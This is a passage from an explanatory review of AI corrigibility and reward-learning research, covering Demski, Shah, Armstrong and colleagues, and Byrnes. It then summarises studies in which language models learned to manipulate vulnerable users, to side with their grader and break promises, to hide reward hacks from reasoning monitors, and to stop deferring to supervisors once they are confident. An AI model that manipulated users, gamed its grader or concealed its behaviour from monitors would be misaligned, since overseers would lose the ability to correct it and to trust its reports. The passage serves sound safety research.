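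Shah asked what would happen if people could give no useful feedback above level five. Demski replied that if the only obstacle was limited working memory, the system should reason as if it had received the feedback people would give with better memories. He admitted that one tempting but wrong way to extrapolate is to copy people's incompetence at high levels. People would have to teach the system to avoid this, for instance by showing it cases where they habitually reason in a way they don't endorse.

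Shah doubted that a system needs to meet all of Demski's criteria, partly because he hoped it could learn a reasonable idea of being helpful or of accepting correction. In that case, he wrote, "it seems like we're probably fine." Demski answered that people who care about safety should replace "probably fine" with an actual estimate, or with a sketch of the research that would justify confidence. Shah agreed that the phrase was not an argument, but did not accept that systems need to be secure against every failure someone can imagine. In his view, the goal is to avoid building a system that works against its developers, who can inspect and test it throughout training.

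As a practical alternative, Shah proposed a whitelist of situations in which developers trust the system. A classifier checks whether a situation is on the list, and if it isn't, the system reverts to a safe, simple policy. Developers lengthen the list as they learn more. If the method reaches its limits, the system fails to complete tasks but does no harm. This depends on the classifier recognising unfamiliar situations, which developers would have to test.

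Demski's worry that developers may underestimate their system also applies to this approach. His example was GPT-3, an early language model that could imitate many kinds of people but showed little of what it knew when it continued an ordinary person's text. He also argued that his agenda only anticipates the next step in an existing trend. Developers moved from writing policies by hand to optimising loss functions, then to learning those functions from people, and he argued that they will eventually want to automate the next step too.

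Shah still wanted to know what all this adds to learning from comparisons, which he thought could already produce a careful interpreter. Demski replied that learning from comparisons doesn't account for errors that people agree they make, such as judging more harshly before lunch. Later evidence partly supports both of them. Language models have become good at inferring what a typical speaker means, as Shah expected, but the models tested with Pia and Lisa hardly adjusted to the individual speaker, which Demski would want them to do.

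Demski conceded that his scheme may need a system so competent and well aligned that the hard part is already done before the scheme begins. Shah liked one of Demski's arguments much more than the list of criteria. Demski argued that if no reasoning people would approve of can solve a problem, then no trustworthy method can, so a system that extends human-approved reasoning as far as possible does as well as anyone could ask.

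### Later work on systems that accept correction

Few researchers have developed recursive quantilizers further. *value learning in the absence of ground truth*, a post from 2024, compares them with two other ideas for learning values when no fixed set of human values exists. One treats moral agreements as conventions that people could have settled differently, and the other combines a person's past, present and future values. The post ranks Demski's recursive quantilizers as the most promising because they have a built-in notion of improvement and never treat any values as final. It also describes them as the least clear to implement and says they ignore the problem of comparing how strongly different people care. These rankings are one author's judgment and don't rest on an experiment.

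Most later work on the conflict falls under corrigibility. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its developers or users try to correct it, or more broadly if it keeps them informed and in control. It predicts a trade-off as systems become more reliable, because users may prefer an agent that works without consulting them.

One line of research tries to derive this cooperation from uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that a system has a reason to let people correct it if it is unsure of its goal and treats their interventions as evidence about that goal. This reason weakens if the system is overconfident or people act irrationally. The paper also cites a result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell that when people make mistakes, a system that infers their preferences can serve them better than one that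 obeys them literally.

A small calculation shows why this threatens robust listening. Suppose a plan will either gain 10 or lose 10, and a supervisor correctly approves or vetoes plans 90% of the time. If the system gives the plan a probability p of being good, acting without asking is worth 20p − 10 on average, and asking first is worth 10p − 1. At p = 0.5, asking is worth 4 and acting without asking is worth 0. The two are equal at p = 0.9, and above that the system does better by not asking. It therefore stops deferring once its confidence in the plan exceeds the supervisor's reliability, whether or not that confidence is justified. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) likewise hypothesizes that a system which learns the preferences of an imperfectly rational person will eventually lose its corrigibility as it becomes certain of them.

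Some evidence suggests that language models prefer to keep their values. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to evaluate futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. The paper notes that this doesn't show models actively resisting correction, and a stated preference about the future may have little effect on what a model does.

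Other researchers design systems to accept correction regardless of what they have learned. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) points out that RLHF combines every norm into one learned score, so nothing guarantees that obeying an off switch will outweigh doing the task well. The paper proposes a small set of separate safety values and proves that they keep a system correctable even when it sees only part of its surroundings or can copy itself.

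*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead changes the agent's goal. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could also block all future changes to its goal without losing any reward. It then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward and disregards later steps. Because the prediction already assumes that the changes are blocked, the agent gains nothing by actually blocking them. Hudson proves that goals changed in this way perform as well as any corrigible goal can, and reports corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds and in language models that received the goal in a prompt.

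Both designs protect robust listening by not letting the system reinterpret one kind of feedback. Hudson's agent accepts updates through channels its developers have designated, and an agent with core safety values must respect the off switch. Demski would object that the rest of the system cannot correct such a fixed part, although his own second version also has one, the literal first round. Fixing the meaning of a stop command does little harm, since a mistaken stop usually wastes only some time, but doing the same for a rating or a comment would bring back all the errors that reinterpretation is meant to remove.

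## The incentive to steer feedback and its interpretation

A system that obeys every correction can still influence which corrections people give. Suppose it has to learn whether a reviewer wants long or short summaries, and long ones earn it more reward because they are easier to write well. It could wait to ask her until she has plenty of time to read, or show her a clumsy short summary first. It could also choose which of her colleagues will explain what she means by "too long". Even if every answer were sincere, the answers would still lead the system towards the easier goal.

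This incentive arises when a system acts while it is still learning its reward function. If developers collect all their comparisons before they train a language model, the model cannot change them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses the case where learning and acting overlap, so that the agent can optimise people's feedback.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

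In one example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its own goal. Banking is the easier career, so a child who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10, compared with 1 for a child who wants to be a doctor.

A learning process gives P(R | h), the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. The average reward function after that history is

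e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R.

The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever the agent does, and riggable otherwise. An agent with an unriggable process may still learn something surprising, but it can't push the result in a chosen direction on average.

The stronger property is being uninfluenceable. Here the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment μ, and the agent's actions can only help it find out what those facts are:

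P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

Whether the child's learning has these properties depends on what the parents might say.

| What the parents might say | Riggable | Influenceable |
|---|---|---|
| Both say banker or both say doctor, with equal probability | No | No |
| Each says either, independently and with equal probability | No | Yes |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Yes | Yes |

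In the first case, asking either parent reveals the same fact. In the last case, the child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask. In the middle case, each parent has a 50% chance of saying banker, so the choice of parent doesn't change the average. But when the parents would disagree, the child's choice still decides its goal, so no fact about the world had settled that goal beforehand.

An agent can exploit even an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the coin lands, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

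Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the counterpart may involve strange goals. When the parents answer independently, for example, a child whose parents would both say banker is given, in one counterpart, a reward of 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function. So the equivalence doesn't guarantee that the agent learns what its designers meant.

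### What a rigging agent will sacrifice

Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother costs 1 whichever career the child ends up wanting.

| Choice | Banker reward | Doctor reward | Goal the child adopts | Reward by that goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Although asking the father is better by 1 under both reward functions, the child asks the mother because it compares 9 with 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty", meaning that another policy is sure to do better under every reward function the agent might learn.

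"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" calls a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the expected result of learning. It proves that an agent acting optimally under such a process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse on every reward function it might learn. It also proves that for every riggable process, some reassignment of reward functions to the possible results of learning would lead the agent to choose such a policy. A particular agent with a riggable process may never do so, but the structure of its learning doesn't rule it out.

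They then trained agents on a small grid with money worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The father stood one square from the start and the mother two squares away on the other side. One agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first and, if it asked neither, weighted the two reward functions equally. The other pursued the goal the mother would name, which the researchers treated as correct.

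| What the parents would say | What the first agent does | Its true reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent gives up 0.4 to ask a question whose answer it already knows, because only asking makes the banker function its goal. In the second, it avoids a question for the same reason. Until it asks, it values the money at 4.9 after the penalty for a step, whereas the answer "doctor" would leave it with less than 1. This agent satisfies a literal form of robust listening, since it would accept any answer it received, but it makes sure not to receive one.

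### Learning from what people would have said

The second agent illustrates the remedy that Armstrong and colleagues propose. Developers choose a default policy, and the agent learns the reward function it would have learned by following that policy, whatever it actually does. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will write and put in an envelope in an hour can write that reward function itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the person would have written if the agent had never been switched on, the agent learns nothing about its goal by writing its own message.

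This works for any learning process, but developers must specify far more in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while the system runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that the agent can't manipulate.

The remedy also reduces the value of feedback on the system's own behaviour. If a reviewer complains about a summary the system has just written, she would not have made that complaint had the system been off, so the system can use it only as a clue to what she would have said about something else. Live feedback would then be much less useful to developers who want to correct mistakes they didn't foresee.

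### Complete feedback

Demski starts from the opposite requirement, that people should be able to correct anything. In 2024 he proposed "complete feedback" as a weak form of corrigibility, in which trainers would have an interface that let them make any change they wanted to the system.

Demski describes complete feedback in terms of logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to statements by running a market. Small programs called traders bet on the statements, the prices serve as probabilities, and traders who bet well gain influence. Feedback is complete if the trainer can insert any trader into the market. Demski argues that this lets the trainer correct a bad trader, even though traders bet on statements and not on one another, because a new trader can compute the bad one's trades and cancel them. If the bad trader buys ten shares in a statement, the new one sells ten. Designers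 could also let people change traders' influence directly.

With partial feedback, people can judge only some of what the system represents. The rest consists of hypotheses that help predict those judgments. Reinforcement learning works this way, and its observations and rewards can't rule out the hypothesis that whatever people will reward is good, or hypotheses that favour seizing control of the reward signal. Complete feedback extends process-level feedback to the whole system, so people can explicitly reject such hypotheses.

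Demski argues that the system would then have no general incentive to avoid correction. If it predicts that its trainer will soon tell it to stand still, it stands still at once. A trainer who doesn't want this can plan to give a more exact instruction, such as "Stand still from the moment I speak until I say otherwise."

However, the system shouldn't adopt every judgment it can predict. Otherwise, if it predicted that flattery would win a trainer's approval, it would treat that future approval as a reason to flatter her now. Demski therefore distinguishes past feedback, which the system always accepts, from anticipated feedback, which it may distrust. Trainers would teach it a notion of legitimacy that excludes feedback obtained through manipulation, and it would have to work to keep their feedback legitimate.

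Demski presents completeness as necessary but far from sufficient. A hypothesis with enough initial influence could still manipulate the trainer into strengthening it unless she noticed and rejected it. The proposal is also unfinished. When a reader asked for the mathematics, Demski agreed that the idea needed a better explanation, and he still has no guarantees about how well such a system would learn.

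### Correction or manipulation

Demski leaves open whether a system can avoid two incentives at once. If it discounts feedback it considers corrupt, it has a reason to change itself so that such feedback can't affect it, and it may be wrong about which feedback is corrupt. If it discounts no feedback, it has a reason to manipulate people into giving feedback that suits it.

Suppose a system is 80% sure that a plan is good. A good plan gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, so it expects to gain 6. It predicts that a reviewer will object and that it will then cancel the plan. If it treats her objection as corrupt, cancelling seems to forfeit the expected gain of 6, so blocking the objection seems worthwhile. But suppose she in fact objects to 90% of bad plans and only 10% of good ones. Her objection should then lower the system's confidence to 31%, which makes the plan worth about −3.8.

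Suppose a system assigns a value of 10 to any plan its user approves, however it got the approval, and 0 to any plan the user rejects. If an honest description wins approval half the time and a misleading one wins it 90% of the time, the expected value is 5 for being honest and 9 for misleading the user. This incentive would disappear if the system judged that approval obtained by misleading the user doesn't count. But a system that can make that judgment can also decide that an unwelcome objection doesn't count.

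Complete feedback narrows the problem, because the system accepts everything people have already told it, including what they said about legitimacy. Trainers can therefore correct a mistaken notion of legitimacy if they do so in time, but the system may act first to stop them.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy in effect fixes the definition of legitimate feedback in advance, as whatever people would have said under the default policy. Demski would have people teach the system the definition and revise it. This keeps the definition open to correction, but the system might influence this teaching too.

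### Byrnes's objections

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes questioned the proposal in the comments. He associates logical induction with beliefs and corrigibility with desires, so the power to make a system believe that the sky is green struck him as an odd example of corrigibility. Demski answered that the market's statements can also represent what is desirable. He added that even a system built only to predict needs correction, because its predictions affect the world when people act on them and because users can extract plans from it by asking it what they would do if they were about to succeed.

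Byrnes also warned that trainers' edits may conflict with the rest of training. Suppose training continually adjusts part of a system to improve its predictions, and trainers insert a false belief about biological weapons. The belief makes the predictions worse, so further training may teach the system to bypass it.

He sees no such conflict where several predictions would each be self-fulfilling. A system that stands up because it expects to has predicted correctly, but it would have been just as accurate if it had expected to stay seated and done so. People can therefore use feedback to choose between the two predictions. Byrnes would describe this as giving the system preferences.

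His warning matters for Demski's main case, the hypothesis that whatever people will reward is good. This hypothesis gains influence by predicting rewards accurately, so training for accuracy may rebuild it after people have rejected it. A system could avoid this by separating prediction from approval. It could still predict that flattery gets high ratings without treating those ratings as evidence that flattery is good. Trainers would then have to keep prediction and approval separate inside the system, which is harder than deleting one bad hypothesis.

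Byrnes also doubted that a powerful system needs hypotheses rich enough to contain goals of their own. Its model of the world could be a restricted kind of program, such as a network of probabilities, with the goals elsewhere in the system. Demski maintains that any sufficiently rich set of hypotheses includes some that pursue goals, and that checking predictions against the truth can't remove them. If Byrnes is right that a restricted model would be enough, designers could avoid part of this problem without complete feedback.

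Byrnes asked whether observation-utility agents might solve the problem in principle. Such an agent evaluates predicted outcomes by its current values and doesn't aim at the reward signal itself. This reduces its incentive to manipulate, since it gains nothing by seizing the signal. But if its current values are wrong and it expects people to change them, it will judge the change to be bad by those same values, which gives it a reason to resist correction.

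### Training on users' approval

Reinforcement learning on people's approval is the kind of partial feedback Demski describes. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models this way with simulated users in settings that resembled practical use. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

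Targeting makes the behaviour hard to find. When 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 36% of the time. Average ratings would not help much either, because manipulated users give good ratings.

The experiment shows that training can produce manipulation without anyone asking for it when manipulation earns more approval than honest help. It doesn't show that the models understood their training or wanted approval for its own sake. The users were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how often real people would reward such tactics. This manipulation also differs from rigging in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because the models influenced the people whose ratings supplied the reward rather than changing which reward function they would learn.

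### Siding with the grader

In training, an automated process called a grader scores a model's answers. A model that does what people want and one that does whatever its grader rewards will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what people want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on these beliefs.

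They fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader preferred one coding style and that users preferred the alternative. For the other copy, they reversed the claims. The measure is the difference

(rate of the style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't).

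A positive difference means that the model favours the grader's preference over the opposing party's. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a model might disbelieve a strange preference stated in its prompt, or recognise the prompt as a test. They needed an opposing party because a model told only about the grader's preference might infer that users share it.

To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader.

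They then studied four stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. At each stage they tested which side the model took in conflicts between the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European laws about coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, models from later stages sided more with the grader against each of the others, though the increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. The models' choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that the models hadn't simply become more responsive to instructions in general.

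Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found it could complete its task only by using that tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion and leadership wanted honesty | Broke it when the preferences were reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model followed the grader's preference in both columns. In the second column, it kept its promise 91% of the time, although its developers supposedly preferred a finished task. The same disposition therefore produced honest or dishonest behaviour depending on what the model believed would earn a reward. The researchers found the same pattern in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

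Training that rewards cheating strengthens the tendency to adopt a grader's preferred style. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the tests used to grade them. One, a version of gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other, a version of Kimi K2.5, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

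These results are good evidence that a model can learn to treat its training signal as a target separate from what its developers want. They fit Demski's claim that rewards alone can't rule out the hypothesis that whatever earns a reward is good. Højmark and colleagues add that correcting such a model may only teach it what the grader rewards in one more situation.

But siding with a grader is different from steering one, and the models in these tests didn't try to change what the grader preferred or what people would later teach them. The trend also comes from a single training run, measured mostly on short programming tasks, and the models had no safety training. Fine-tuning on invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. A future model that notices the inserted beliefs might hide its reaction, so a low score wouldn't prove that it is indifferent to reward.

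### Training on written reasoning

One response to a model that optimises for its grader's approval is to grade its reasoning as well as its answers. A small Google training run, not part of any production model, shows how this can go wrong. The run applied training pressure to the model's written reasoning, and Google later analysed how this affected reward hacks, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

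Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, while the model used hacking-related terms 61% less often. The share of hacks that it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the 26% rise reflects the real number of hacks. For every 1,000 hacks at the start, 888 were mentioned in the model's reasoning and 112 were not. By the end there would be 1,260 hacks, with about 801 mentioned and 459 not. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would see a fall of about a tenth, although the total had risen by about a quarter.

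Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the explanation that the pressure on its reasoning taught the model not to mention its hacks. The comparison doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything, because training can make certain words rarer without giving the model a plan to deceive. Two small runs also don't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

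Written reasoning can also become misleading when training doesn't score it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models that learned to hack coding tasks. When training included a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, the models hacked but wrote as if they were really solving the problem. Leaving written reasoning out of the score removes one cause of misleading reasoning but doesn't ensure that the reasoning is reliable.

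The difficulty for Demski's proposal is that judging a model's written reasoning isn't the same as correcting the process that produces its answers. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. People who saw only the text would have had nothing to correct in those episodes. To give complete feedback, trainers would need tools that reach the internal process, and they would have to check that their corrections changed it.
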